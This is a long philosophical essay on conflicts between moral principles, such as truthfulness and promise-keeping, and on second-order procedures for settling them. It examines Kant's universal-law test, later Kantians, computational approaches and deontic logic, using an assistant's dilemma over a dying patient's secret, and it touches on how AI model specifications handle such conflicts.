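# Conflicts between moral principles and the second-order procedures that settle them, for people and for machines

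## What it means for moral principles to conflict

Most people accept several general moral principles, such as "do not lie" and "keep your promises", and can usually follow them all. In some situations, however, two principles require incompatible acts, and the principles alone do not determine what a person should do. Philosophers have discussed such conflicts since Plato, and courts face them routinely. AI developers face them too, because they train language models to follow written lists of principles.

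Suppose an assistant, either a person or a machine, is looking after a seriously ill man and has promised him not to let his daughter find out. One evening she asks directly whether her father is ill. The assistant has always answered her questions about him freely, so a refusal, a change of subject, or a request for time to speak to her father first would reveal the truth as plainly as a yes. Only saying no would keep the secret, and that would be a lie, so the assistant must either lie or break the promise.

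The wording of the promise matters. If the assistant had promised only not to *tell* her, it could have kept the promise by staying silent, but silence is not enough to keep a promise not to let her learn.

A *principle* is a general moral norm, such as "Do not lie", that counts for or against many kinds of act without naming every case. Two principles *conflict* when both apply and no available act satisfies both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* takes its first example from Plato's *Republic*, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone mad. He ought to return the weapon, and he ought to protect people from harm. Hardly anyone finds this difficult, since preventing harm plainly overrides returning the weapon. So a conflict need not be a *genuine dilemma*, a term philosophers reserve for conflicts in which neither requirement overrides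 the other. The assistant's situation is closer to that of a defence lawyer whose client has just committed perjury, and who must both keep the client's confidences and be candid with the court.

In the patient's case, the assistant faces a conflict whether or not a promise to do wrong can bind, because it never promised to lie. It promised to keep a secret, which on most days it could have done by staying silent, but the daughter's question left no honest way to keep it. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that no promise can oblige a person to do what is in itself unlawful, so if lying is unlawful in this sense, a promise to lie binds nobody. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, connects this position with the idea that people can promise away only the liberty they already have. He inclines to the opposite view, that prior duties do not as such limit what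 a promise can bind one to. Conflicts can arise, as Owens argues, through no fault of the person caught in them, and they need not be tragic. For example, a parent may have to choose between a promised lunch and a child waiting outside school.

Suppose a moral theory consists only of these two principles. Given the facts, it forbids the assistant from answering no and also forbids every other answer. This is an *indeterminate verdict*, meaning that the principles and the facts together do not fix which act the assistant must perform. A theory can fail in this way by recommending incompatible acts, as here, or by recommending nothing, which the philosopher Thomas Hill calls a "gap". A theory that permits either of two acts still gives a determinate answer that a person can act on. For example, if a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, a theory may require her to save one of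 them and let her choose which.

"Do not lie" and "keep your promises" are *first-order norms*, norms about what to do. A *second-order norm* is a norm about other norms, for example which of them prevails or how to apply them. *The Procedure of Morality* (Herstein and Malcai 2024) classes a norm as second-order if it has one normative term inside the scope of another. "It is wrong to punish a person for a permissible act" is second-order because "permissible" is part of the description of what is wrong. The paper also identifies procedural norms, which concern *how* to deal with other norms and are neutral about the outcome. For example, the rule that a criminal court may convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt guides the judge's reasoning but leaves the verdict open. The norm about punishment is not procedural, since it directly settles whether the punishment is wrong.

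The same distinction applies to the patient's case. "When truthfulness and a promise conflict, keep the promise" is a second-order norm that fixes the outcome, because it requires the assistant to lie. "When they conflict, ask the ethics committee and do as it decides" is also second-order, but nobody can predict from it what the daughter will hear. Only the rule about the committee is a *second-order procedure*, a way of reaching a decision that does not itself specify which decision is right.

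Writing exceptions into moral principles does not remove the need for second-order norms, because somebody still has to settle which principle gets the exception, which was the original question. "Do not lie, except to keep a promise" is as easy to write as "keep your promises, except where that takes a lie". The same question arises for the philosopher Alan Donagan's view that moral rules hold absolutely because they contain tacit conditions.

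### Three troubles that look alike

The assistant's problem is that two clear principles require incompatible acts. People often confuse this with vagueness and with disagreement, which have different solutions.

First, vagueness can leave it unsettled whether someone has made a promise. This could happen in the earlier case if the patient had murmured "this stays between us" and the assistant had nodded while doing something else. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, J. Robert G. Williams describes a voter who may or may not have promised his vote to a candidate called Mary at a party. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was neither clearly sober nor clearly too drunk to make a binding promise. He has all the facts, and they do not settle whether he promised. The content of a promise can also be vague. If a father promises his family not to work at the weekend, the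 vagueness of "work" and "weekend" carries over to his duties, even if the principle of promise-keeping is precise.

"Lie" also has borderline cases. Suppose the assistant tells the daughter that her father was out in the garden this morning, which is true but will mislead her. A sharper definition of "lie" would help decide whether the assistant has lied. It would not help with the case as first described, where no one doubts that a promise was made or that answering "no" would be a lie.

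People can disagree about a moral question even when the words are clear and neither person feels conflicted. The day nurse may find it obvious that one should not lie to a daughter, while the night nurse finds it just as obvious that one should keep a patient's secret. Some philosophers who believe in moral facts partly attribute moral disagreement to vagueness. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, reports the obvious worry that people who meet a borderline case usually come to agree that it is borderline. For example, people rarely argue for long about whether a one-year-old cat is still a kitten. If the two nurses are still arguing after a month, vague words are probably not the whole explanation.

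*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) finds all three problems in OpenAI's *model specification*, a document in which a developer states the principles its language models should follow. The researchers generated more than 400,000 user requests that force a trade-off between two values, and checked samples of the models' responses against the specification. Some requests sought risky information that a legitimate researcher might also want, so answering broke the safety restrictions and refusing broke the instruction to assume best intentions. It was also unclear what the instruction to take an objective point of view required when a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions.

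Three language models judged whether each of 5,000 responses complied with the specification, and each pair of models agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement at best, and kappa does not show why the models disagreed.

Individual cases show the difference between an unclear principle and a conflict between principles. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the response supplied it. One judge passed the response and another flagged it, because the principle of factual accuracy does not settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. A better definition of accuracy would help here. In another case, the response refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's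 account of surviving the Holocaust in slang and emojis. One judge accepted the refusal under a principle that allows pushback against requests that harm the user's own interests, while another rejected it under a principle that allows users to transform their own material. To settle this case, the developer needs a norm about which principle prevails.

### Answers nobody knows and answers that do not exist

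Suppose the assistant has thought hard and still cannot tell whether to lie. Perhaps one principle prevails and the assistant has failed to see which. Philosophers call this an *epistemic* conflict, and everyone accepts that such conflicts occur. Or perhaps neither principle prevails. This is an *ontological* conflict, and philosophers dispute whether such conflicts exist.

Bernard Williams, Ruth Barcan Marcus, Bas van Fraassen, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Lisa Tessman have all argued that genuine moral dilemmas exist, some of them on the ground that guilt is fitting whatever the agent chooses. Kant, who denied that duties can conflict, rejected such dilemmas, as did Mill, Ross and, more recently, Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman. Some opponents also argue that a genuine dilemma contradicts basic principles of the logic of obligation. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) states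 the denial in a way that fits the assistant well: breaking a promise is usually wrong, but when it is right, the person who breaks it may owe an apology without having done wrong.

Owens takes a position between these, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in holding that a person can have an obligation to do something that they ought not to do. The assistant who tells the daughter the truth would then wrong the patient even if it ought to tell her. On this view obligations really conflict, but the question of what to do can still have a single answer.

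An answer can also be missing because nothing fixes how two goods compare. Robert Williams, following the philosopher John Broome, imagines someone with a bag of goods to give either to a charity for the homeless or to one for the arts. It may be clear how much each gift would achieve, but on their view there is still no fact about how much art is worth one night of somebody sleeping rough. By contrast, Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness holds that sharp boundaries exist everywhere but people cannot know where they lie. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, defended the view that hard legal cases have right answers.

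Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, rejects both ignorance and indeterminacy as the explanation. Her argument carries over to the assistant as follows:

1. Lying is neither better nor worse than telling the truth here.
2. A slightly improved lie, one that also spares the daughter a sleepless night before an examination, is better than the plain lie.
3. The improved lie is still not better than telling the truth.
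4. So the plain lie and the truth were not equally good, because if they had been, any improvement would have tipped the balance.

Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Her argument depends on a firm judgement at step 1. She gets one from choices such as lemon sorbet against apple pie, where the chooser is the authority on their own taste, and argues that practical certainty is enough in other cases. The assistant has no such authority over the ethics of lying, so a reader who suspects that it simply doesn't know which option is better can still dispute step 1.

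The distinction affects what it makes sense to do next. Someone who does not know an answer can gather evidence or ask a wiser colleague. Robert Williams points out that doing so seems out of place for someone who knows there is no fact to find. The assistant is unlikely to know which situation it is in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that failing to see which obligation prevails does not show that none does. But believing that there is a right answer does not supply one, and the daughter still needs a reply.

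### Why a system cannot leave the matter open

A decision-making system has to act even when a philosopher could call the conflict indeterminate and stop, because whatever it does next is its answer. In the patient's case, refusing and delaying both give the secret away. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a camp guard orders a mother to choose which of her two children will die and says he will have both killed if she chooses neither, so refusing to choose is the worst of her options. The requests that set OpenAI's safety restrictions against its instruction to assume best intentions are far less terrible, but refusing them also breaks a principle.

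People face this too, but with a machine the same choice recurs more often and someone else has made it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies the latitude of annotators, the people or programs that judge which of two outputs is better. A model then learns from these judgments. In the paper's example, a user feels tired and cannot concentrate. Accuracy, referral to experts and sparing the user anxiety are all good principles for a reply, and an annotator's preferred reply depends on which principle that annotator puts first. The label records the preference but not the reason for it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) makes the same point about specifications with contradictions or gaps, where annotators and training algorithms have to arbitrate and so have a good deal of discretion. Somebody has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, what the machine will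 tell the daughter.

A court's bad decision is made in one case, and later courts can correct the precedent before it shapes many others. But Buyl and colleagues warn that a trained model's way of resolving a conflict "can be instantly replicated across millions of interactions".

The options also change when the same kind of case recurs. A refusal gives the father's secret away only because the assistant normally answers such questions. A system that declined every question about anyone's health would reveal nothing by declining, but it would leave the daughters of healthy men without an answer. Once families learn of a standing policy of lying for patients, "he is well" reassures no one, including those whose fathers are well. Someone must adopt either policy before the first daughter asks, so it is too late for the assistant in this case.

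Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several devices for settling conflicts between principles. Ranking places one principle above the other in advance, so the assistant only has to look up whether truthfulness or promise-keeping comes first. Weighing compares the two in the particular case, such as this promise to this patient against this lie to his daughter. A final authority, such as a court or a committee, interprets the principles, and its interpretation binds the assistant because that body issued it. With an agreed procedure, such as a vote, people accept the result because of how they reached it. Deciding by precedent means finding an earlier case, perhaps one about another family's secret, and asking whether the differences matter. Rules of interpretation govern how to read the words of a principle or a promise, including whether "let her find out" covers what a daughter infers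 from silence.

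## Why Kant's test does not settle every clash of duties

Immanuel Kant offered one test for every policy of action, so his ethics looks like the theory most likely to settle the patient's case without a committee, a ranking or a precedent. He set the test out in 1785, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*. He restated it in the introduction to his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), which Thomas Abbott translated in *Kant's Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works*: "Act on a maxim which can also hold good as a universal law." A *maxim* is the policy on which a person acts, and a full statement of it gives the act, the circumstances and the end. In its usual modern form the test has four steps:

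1. State the maxim: "In these circumstances I will do this act, in order to achieve this end."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone in those circumstances does the same, and everyone knows it.
3. Ask whether the policy could exist and still work in that world. If it could not, the maxim contains a *contradiction in conception*.
4. If it could, ask whether a rational person could want that world, given the things any rational person has to want. If not, the maxim contains a *contradiction in the will*.

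A maxim that passes both questions is permissible. Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he cannot. His maxim fails at step 3 because if everyone short of money did this, nobody would lend on a promise, and the false promise would get him nothing.

### Running the test on the patient's case

The assistant's maxim for lying might be: "I will lie when only a lie will keep a secret I have promised to keep." Whether this could work as a universal policy depends on how common such secrets are. Suppose a hundred worried daughters ask carers about their fathers, and fifty of the fathers are seriously ill. If five of the ill fathers have made their carers promise secrecy, and those carers lie, then fifty-five daughters hear that all is well, and for fifty of them, or 91%, it is true. A daughter who knew these figures would still have good reason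 to believe the answer, so the lie would still work. If forty of the ill fathers have made their carers promise secrecy, ninety daughters hear that all is well, and it is true for only 56% of them. A daughter then learns little from the answer, so the lie protects hardly anyone.

The maxim for telling the truth might be: "When I can keep a promised secret only by lying, I will break the promise to avoid lying." If everyone acted on this, patients would know that a promise of secrecy lasts only until somebody asks a direct question. Such a promise is less than the father wanted, but it still has some value because most people never ask. The assistant could also still achieve its end, since it can avoid lying whether or not anybody trusts its promises, whereas the borrower needs the lender's trust.

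Both results change when the description changes.

| Maxim | If everyone acted on it | Result at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lie whenever a lie would spare someone distress | Nobody would believe a reassurance | Fails |
| Lie when only a lie will keep a promised secret | Daughters would believe reassurances if such secrets were rare | Passes if they are rare |
| Break a promise whenever keeping it has become unwelcome | Nobody would rely on a promise | Fails |
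| Break a promise of secrecy when only a lie would keep it | Patients would rely on secrecy until someone asked | Passes |

Kant's test forbids both of the assistant's options under the two broad descriptions, and permits both under the two narrow ones if the secrets are rare. It favours one option only if somebody describes that option narrowly and the other broadly, in which case the choice of descriptions determines the result.

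A Kantian can reply that the maxim under test must be the one the person really acts on. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* (2023) points out that a maxim devised to get round a duty does not count, but it accepts that context belongs in a maxim. For example, working as a cook to earn a living is an acceptable policy, but working as a cook for the Nazis to earn a living is not. The Kantian's reply rules out a maxim to which an assistant has added "on a Tuesday" to make the case look rare. It does not help here, because an honest assistant really does have both the promise and the lie in mind, so its honest maxims are the narrow ones, and both can pass step 3.

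Step 4 does not decide between the two policies either. A rational person has to want the conditions for pursuing their own ends. The daughter cannot decide how to spend her father's last months if her source of information lies to her. The father loses control over who knows about his illness if carers disclose it to anyone who asks. Someone who imagined being the daughter and then the father would object to both policies.

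### Perfect and imperfect duties

Kant's division of duties into perfect and imperfect seems to offer a way to settle these clashes. On the most familiar account, a maxim that fails at step 3 violates a *perfect duty*, which requires or forbids definite acts and leaves no room for choice. A maxim that fails only at step 4 violates an *imperfect duty*, which requires a person to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but lets them choose when to act for it and how much to do.

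Many readers of Kant add that perfect duties always prevail over imperfect ones. *Moral Dilemma and Moral Sense* gives the example of someone who has promised to repay a $500 loan on a certain date and then learns of a natural disaster whose victims the money could help. On the usual reading of Kant, the borrower must repay the loan and has no obligation at all to give that $500 away.

Salam (2014), in *Perfect and Imperfect Rights, Duties and Obligations*, calls this the priority claim and regards it as Kant's actual method for resolving moral conflicts, but argues that Kant never justified it. Salam counts twelve ways in which Kant distinguishes perfect from imperfect duties. For example, perfect duties allow no exceptions, can be enforced by other people, correspond to somebody's rights, or forbid acts where imperfect duties call for them. Salam argues that these distinctions are not entirely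 consistent with one another and that none of them supports the priority claim. He defends the weaker claim that the perfect duty must prevail in some conflicts and that the agent is free to choose in all the others.

*Can Kant tell us what to do?* rejects the priority claim on other grounds. A person has latitude in carrying out an imperfect duty because human powers are limited, but the article denies that these limits ever cancel the duty.

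This dispute bears on one of Salam's own examples. An unreasonable company owner orders ten employees to count a day's sales independently, which is slow work. After several of them have reached the same total, their manager could excuse the rest and report that all ten agreed. Honesty is a perfect duty and helping colleagues is an imperfect one, so if the priority claim were sound, the manager would have to report honestly.

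The distinction between perfect and imperfect duties would not help the assistant choose, because truthfulness and promise-keeping both count as perfect. Kant treats lying and breaking a promise as definite acts that a person must not commit, and the assistant has no latitude over how much of either duty to fulfil. In *Between formal wrongs and fatal truths*, Sánchez Polo (2026) describes Kant's position on lying as a defence of truthfulness as a perfect duty.

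Which of the two duties is *more* perfect depends on the criterion. Timmermann (2025) explains in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that by the 1790s Kant, in his ethics, treated truthfulness as a duty that speakers owe to themselves. If so, the daughter has no right to truthfulness, but the father has a right to what the assistant promised him, so ranking the duties by rights favours the promise. Ranking prohibitions above requirements favours truthfulness, because "do not lie" only requires the assistant to refrain from something, while the promise now requires it to say "no".

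### Grounds of obligation

Kant explicitly discussed conflicts of duty in only one passage of his published work (*Metaphysics of Morals* 6:224). He argues there that a duty makes an act necessary, and that two opposite acts cannot both be necessary at the same time. So if the assistant has a duty to tell the truth, lying to keep the promise is not a duty, and is even contrary to duty. Kant concludes that a conflict of duties is inconceivable.

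Kant allows that a person's *grounds of obligation* can conflict. A ground of obligation is a consideration that supports a duty but may be too weak to bind in the case at hand. When two grounds conflict, the stronger ground prevails. Kant does not call it the stronger obligation, because on his view there was only ever one obligation. The assistant has a promise that supports one answer and a principle of truthfulness that supports the other, and at most one of them amounts to a duty.

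On Kant's account, a defeated duty disappears entirely, as a belief does when someone discovers it is mistaken. *Moral Dilemma and Moral Sense* illustrates this with a comparison from Bernard Williams. Suppose someone believes that the Houston Astros will win the World Series and also that a National League team will. When they learn that the Astros play in the American League, they drop the second belief rather than hold it a little less strongly. By contrast, someone who wants two pairs of shoes and can afford only one still wants the other pair after choosing. Williams thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire, because a person who rightly breaks a promise still owes something.

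The passage gives no way to tell which ground is stronger, and the assistant needs one. Readers have drawn very different methods from it. Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016), for instance, records a dispute over whether it supports Mark White's account of how Kantians should settle conflicts. The most obvious criterion, that the ground of a perfect duty is stronger than that of an imperfect one, fails here for the reasons already given. Kant could not measure strength by how much good each answer would do, because he denies that good results make an act a duty. If the stronger ground is instead the one on which everyone could act, the assistant is back at the universal law test, which both maxims passed.

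Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, reads the passage sympathetically and confirms that it leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. He also takes grounds of obligation more seriously than the comparison with a mistaken belief suggests. On his account, a ground is the result of a valid argument that the agent correctly judges to apply to the situation, although another ground can defeat it. Because the argument was valid, a defeated ground can still give rise to regret, for example, or to the apology that a truthful assistant might owe the father.

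Timmermann concedes that it is difficult to determine in theory what makes some grounds stronger than others. He also holds that grounds conflict only within ethics, not in the part of morality that law can enforce. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* quotes him as linking these conflicts to the wider class of duties, whose laws do not bind immediately and without restriction. If he is right, 6:224 explains how a duty to help can give way, but it is much less clear that it covers a collision between two strict duties, such as the one in the patient's case.

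Alan Donagan, a twentieth-century philosopher in Kant's tradition, considered cases where neither ground is stronger. He was replying to Ruth Barcan Marcus, whose example of identical twins in danger resembles the two drowning swimmers. Donagan argued that the rescuer has one duty, to save one twin or the other, not a separate duty to save each, so a rescuer who saves one leaves no duty unfulfilled. Marcus thought this did not match experience, because people in such situations feel guilt as well as sadness.

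Donagan's answer is plausible for the twins because one principle supports both rescues and the rescuer cannot carry out both. It is harder to apply to the assistant. "Lie or break the promise, as you choose" would be a determinate verdict, but it permits the assistant to do what one of its two principles forbids. A defender of that verdict has to show that the two grounds are equally strong, and Kant gives no way to measure their strength.

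### The essay on lying

In one famous case Kant did say which consideration wins. In 1797 Benjamin Constant, a French political writer, wrote that "a German philosopher" considered it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. Constant objected that truth is owed only to those who have a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that harms others. Kant replied in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, where he defended an absolute duty of truthfulness, which Timmermann notes he had not previously done in print.

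Kant limits the question to cases where a person must answer yes or no. Timmermann explains that silence is not an option because, in the traditional versions, the pursuer has a drawn weapon and threatens the householder too. The assistant is in a similar position, though it faces no weapon, because it usually answers the daughter freely.

Kant admits that a lie would not wrong the murderer, who is forcing the answer unjustly. But he argues that a liar wrongs mankind as a whole, even if he harms nobody in particular. The liar does what he can to make declarations in general unbelievable, and rights founded on contract depend on people being able to believe them. Kant allows no exceptions, because an exception would destroy the universality that makes something a principle. Constant had suggested that "middle principles" could connect a general principle to difficult cases, but Kant accepts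 them only as closer definitions of how a principle applies.

Kant also argues that the householder must answer for the friend's death if his lie leads to it. Suppose the householder says that the friend is not at home, unaware that he has slipped out, and the murderer leaves and meets the friend in the street. Had the householder told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house. If the friend had died anyway, the death would have been an accident for which the householder was not to blame.

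These arguments also apply to the patient's case. If the assistant lies and the daughter leaves on a long journey during which her father dies, Kant would hold the assistant answerable for the farewell she missed, but he would count it as misfortune if the assistant told her the truth and she broke down. Kant also denies that anyone can have a right to make another person lie for his benefit, which is the right the father is claiming. On this argument, the assistant must tell the daughter that her father is ill.

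Kant's argument from contracts is not strong. He calls truthfulness the basis of all duties founded on contract, and so allows no exceptions to it. But the assistant would be lying to keep an agreement, and would break one by telling the truth. Broken promises of secrecy also damage the trust that contracts need. Even if promising depends on truthfulness in general, it does not follow that every truthful answer outranks every promise. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate". He traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis, and thinks Kant revived it to have something to say to Constant.

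Scholars also disagree about whether the essay belongs to Kant's ethics at all. Timmermann classes it as philosophy of law and distinguishes it from two other positions Kant held. In the 1770s Kant thought lying wrong because it violated a tacit agreement to exchange information, which left room for untruths that do not count as lies. By the 1790s he thought lying corrupted the liar, and he allowed no exceptions. The essay relies on neither view. Salam reads the essay as moral philosophy and treats the ban on lying as an instance of the claim that perfect duties always prevail.

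If Timmermann is right, the essay shows that the father has no enforceable claim to the assistant's lie, but leaves open whether the assistant acts badly by breaking its word. Kant's ethics of the 1790s still forbids the lie. On Timmermann's reading, however, the ethical ban on lying would have to rest on the idea that lying corrupts the liar, and one may doubt whether a reluctant lie told to keep a promise to a dying man corrupts anyone in the way Kant feared.

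Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, argues that his strict rule describes how people should treat one another in an ideal world, and that dealing with evil calls for special principles, much as war does. Salam rejects this proposal because morality is most needed where there is evil, and because such special principles have little support in Kant's writings. Even if Korsgaard is right about the murderer, her proposal does not apply to the assistant's case, because neither the frightened father nor the worried daughter is evil.

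### Donagan, O'Neill and Herman

Later Kantians have tried to show that the conflict disappears, or becomes manageable, once one understands how principles work. Donagan's attempt goes furthest. In *The Theory of Morality* (1977) he writes the limits into the principles themselves. His principle on promises covers only freely made promises to do something morally permissible, so a promise that a person can keep only by doing wrong does not bind. His principle against lying covers only free communication between responsible people, so it does not apply to lying to the murderer.

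The daughter is a responsible adult asking a question in an ordinary conversation, so Donagan's principle forbids lying to her. Keeping the promise would now require a lie, so the promise no longer binds, and the assistant must tell her. The verdict is determinate, and Donagan can explain why the exception belongs in the principle about promises and not in the one about lies. If a promise could override other duties, anyone could make it permissible to hit a stranger by promising a friend to do it. People choose to make promises, and they should not be able to use them to cancel what they already owe to others.

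That is a good reason to deny that promises can license assault. It is less convincing where many people think the prior duty yields to ordinary considerations, such as sparing someone's feelings. The assistant's promise of secrecy was also permissible in itself. Donagan can reply that the assistant should have promised less. Following Aquinas, he accepts that people can trap themselves between wrongs through an earlier fault, and an assistant that promises more than it can honestly deliver may be an example. But his solution requires one of the two duties to exist before the promise. Suppose the assistant had also promised the daughter, a year earlier, to tell her if her father ever fell ill. Each promise was to do something permissible, but the assistant now cannot honestly keep either without breaking the other. The rule that promises cannot license wrongdoing then gives no answer until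 somebody settles which breach would be wrong.

Onora O'Neill doubts that principles were ever meant to settle cases on their own. Across several works, including *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she argues that a principle specifies a type of act, and that no principle fully specifies how to apply it. People have to use practical judgement to find a particular act that satisfies all the principles that apply, much as a designer has to make a chair that is light, strong and cheap. An apparent conflict often disappears when someone thinks of a better option. Where none exists, the person who leaves a requirement unmet may still need to apologise or make arrangements to prevent a repetition.

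This describes well what the assistant should have done earlier. It could have asked the father what to say if his daughter inquired, or urged him to talk to her himself. On the evening in question, though, every reply except a lie gives the secret away, so there is no third option for judgement to find. O'Neill explains how to reduce such conflicts and how to behave after one, but the assistant still has to choose between the two answers. *Can Kant tell us what to do?* reaches a similar position through the trolley problem, in which saving a larger group of people means causing the death of a smaller one. The article concludes that the only acceptable maxim is to strive to save everyone, and that Kant cannot resolve such cases without more information about the circumstances. The corresponding maxim for the assistant, to strive to be honest and keep faith with the father, is a good policy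 but does not settle whether it should say yes or no.

In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), Barbara Herman defends Kant's test against the objection that people can get the result they want by choosing how to describe a maxim. She argues that their upbringing has already taught them *rules of moral salience*, which pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention. Someone who has learned these rules notices that an act would be a lie, or would injure somebody, before any formal reasoning begins. The rules prevent arbitrary descriptions by supplying the terms in which a person describes a maxim, though they are not duties themselves. On Herman's account, the test then yields presumptions against kinds of action, such as deceiving people for one's own advantage, and a person can rebut a presumption with reasons of the right sort.

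Rules of salience would stop the assistant from calling its lie "a few reassuring words" or the breach of its promise "a routine update to the family". That leaves two narrow, honest descriptions, each of which mentions both the promise and the lie. The presumption against deceiving the daughter gives a morally serious reason to set aside the presumption against betraying the father, and vice versa. The night nurse and the day nurse, who disagreed about secrets and lies earlier, may also have learned different rules of salience.

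### Computing the test

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Thomas Powers, 2006) considers whether a program could apply Kant's test by searching maxims for contradictions and sorting them into forbidden, permissible and obligatory. Checking only the maxim itself misses too much. "I will promise falsely when I need money" does not contradict itself, and the problem appears only when the program also has common knowledge about how lenders react. Powers therefore looked at logics for everyday reasoning, in which a rule holds unless there is information to the contrary.

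Such logics have a known difficulty with clashes. In the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's default logic, a program given "normally, do not lie" and "normally, keep promises", together with the facts of the patient's case, derives two sets of conclusions. The assistant breaks its promise in one and lies in the other. Both sets are consistent, and the logic provides no way to choose between them.

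Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, divide the work between logic and observation. They describe each decision as an *action plan*, in which agent *a* takes reasons *C* to justify act *A*. The plan is generalizable if and only if

◇ₐ P( ∀x ( C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

Here ⇒ₓ means that agent *x* regards the reasons as justifying the act, P means that something is physically possible, and ◇ₐ means that *a* can rationally believe it. The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's reasons still applied and the agent still acted on them. This condition is derived by logic, but checking whether it holds requires evidence about the world.

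One of Kim and colleagues' examples is a shoplifter who steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install security, and he could no longer get away with it. Another is an ambulance driver who uses the siren whenever it would shorten the journey, emergency or not. If all ambulance drivers did so, other drivers might stop giving way, which a survey could check. To prevent people from tailoring their plans to pass the test, Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general set that the agent takes as justifying the act. The shoplifter's plan must therefore refer to an item in a shop, because it makes no difference to him that the item is a watch.

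They add two further conditions. A plan must respect autonomy, which means not interfering with other people's ethical plans without their informed consent. It must also produce at least as much total benefit as any available alternative that passes the other two tests. Their example of a driver shows how these conditions can resolve an apparent clash. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another vehicle follows close behind. The driver can rationally believe that braking might not cause a collision, even if that is unlikely, but cannot rationally believe that failing to brake is compatible with the pedestrian's plans. Braking is therefore the only option that passes.

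Kim and colleagues do not consider a clash between truthfulness and a promise, but their conditions are exact enough to apply to the patient's case. The plan to lie is generalizable if such secrets are rare, and the plan to tell the truth is generalizable if people would still confide in carers who reveal secrets when asked directly. A survey could in principle settle both points. The autonomy condition is harder to apply because the assistant, unlike the driver, knows that either choice will defeat someone's plan. Telling the daughter defeats her father's plan to keep his illness from her, and lying defeats her plan to spend his last months with him. Interfering with an unethical plan does not count as a violation, but the definition of an unethical plan is circular here. The father's plan is unethical if it interferes with an ethical plan of his daughter's, and hers is ethical unless it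 interferes with an ethical plan of his.

If both answers did pass the first two tests, the procedure would select the one with the greater total benefit, and so would rely on a principle that Kant rejected. If both fail, the procedure can't compare their benefits, because that comparison covers only alternatives that have passed. It then classifies both the lie and the truth as unethical and gives no way to rank them.

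## What a contradiction does to a system of rules, and how ranking removes it

Kim and colleagues' conditions can leave the assistant with two unethical options, but its other duties don't change. In the best-known formal logic of obligation, by contrast, if the assistant ought to lie and also ought not to lie, it follows that it ought to do everything. Logicians have found several ways to block this inference, but somebody still has to rank one principle above the other, or rewrite one of them, to settle what the assistant should say.

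### How one conflict makes every act obligatory

*Deontic logic* is the study of reasoning about what people ought to do and what they may do. Its best-known system, *standard deontic logic*, adds the symbol O to ordinary logic, so that O(a) means "it ought to be that a". Logicians usually explain the symbol by imagining ideal worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be. O(a) is true if a is true in every ideal world. Two of the system's rules matter here:

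- *Aggregation:* O(a) and O(b) together imply O(a and b). If the assistant ought to visit the father and ought to collect his medicine, it ought to do both.
- *Inheritance:* if a logically implies b, then O(a) implies O(b). If the assistant ought to bring tea and toast, it ought to bring tea.

In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose "it is raining" is both true and false. Then "it is raining or the moon is made of cheese" is true, because its first half is true. But its first half is also false, so the second half must be true.

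Let a stand for "the assistant tells the daughter no". Nothing else would keep the secret, so the promise supports O(a), while truthfulness supports O(not a). Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, a thesis on programming machines to respect legal duties, gives a short derivation that applies here as follows:

1. O(a), from the promise.
2. O(not a), from truthfulness.
3. O(a and not a), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation.
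4. O(b), from line 3 by inheritance, because a contradiction implies every b.

Since b can be any act, the same four lines prove both that the assistant ought to sell the father's piano and that it ought not to. Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. In terms of ideal worlds, no world can contain both the lie and its absence, so there are no ideal worlds, and any claim about all of them is trivially true. The rules then give the assistant no guidance about the daughter or anything else.

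### Forbidding conflicts by axiom

Standard deontic logic prevents the explosion with an axiom that O(a) and O(not a) are never both true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* call it the "No Conflicts" axiom. It is the formal counterpart of Kant's claim that a conflict of duties is inconceivable, but it offers little help to anyone who already has two conflicting norms. If the assistant adds both norms to the system, they contradict the axiom, and every statement follows, including statements that aren't about obligation.

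The axiom also causes trouble where no two principles clash. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* considers somebody who has promised to meet a friend and help her with a task:

1. You ought to keep the promise.
2. It ought to be that if you keep the promise, you do not apologise.
3. If you do not keep the promise, you ought to apologise.
4. You do not keep the promise.

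Lines 1 and 2 imply that you ought not to apologise, and lines 3 and 4 imply that you ought to. Standard deontic logic therefore treats this sensible advice as contradictory. An assistant that told the daughter the truth would need the same advice to work out whether it owed her father an apology. Logicians developed other systems partly because of this problem, and the book chapter *Deontic Logic* calls the name "standard" a misnomer.

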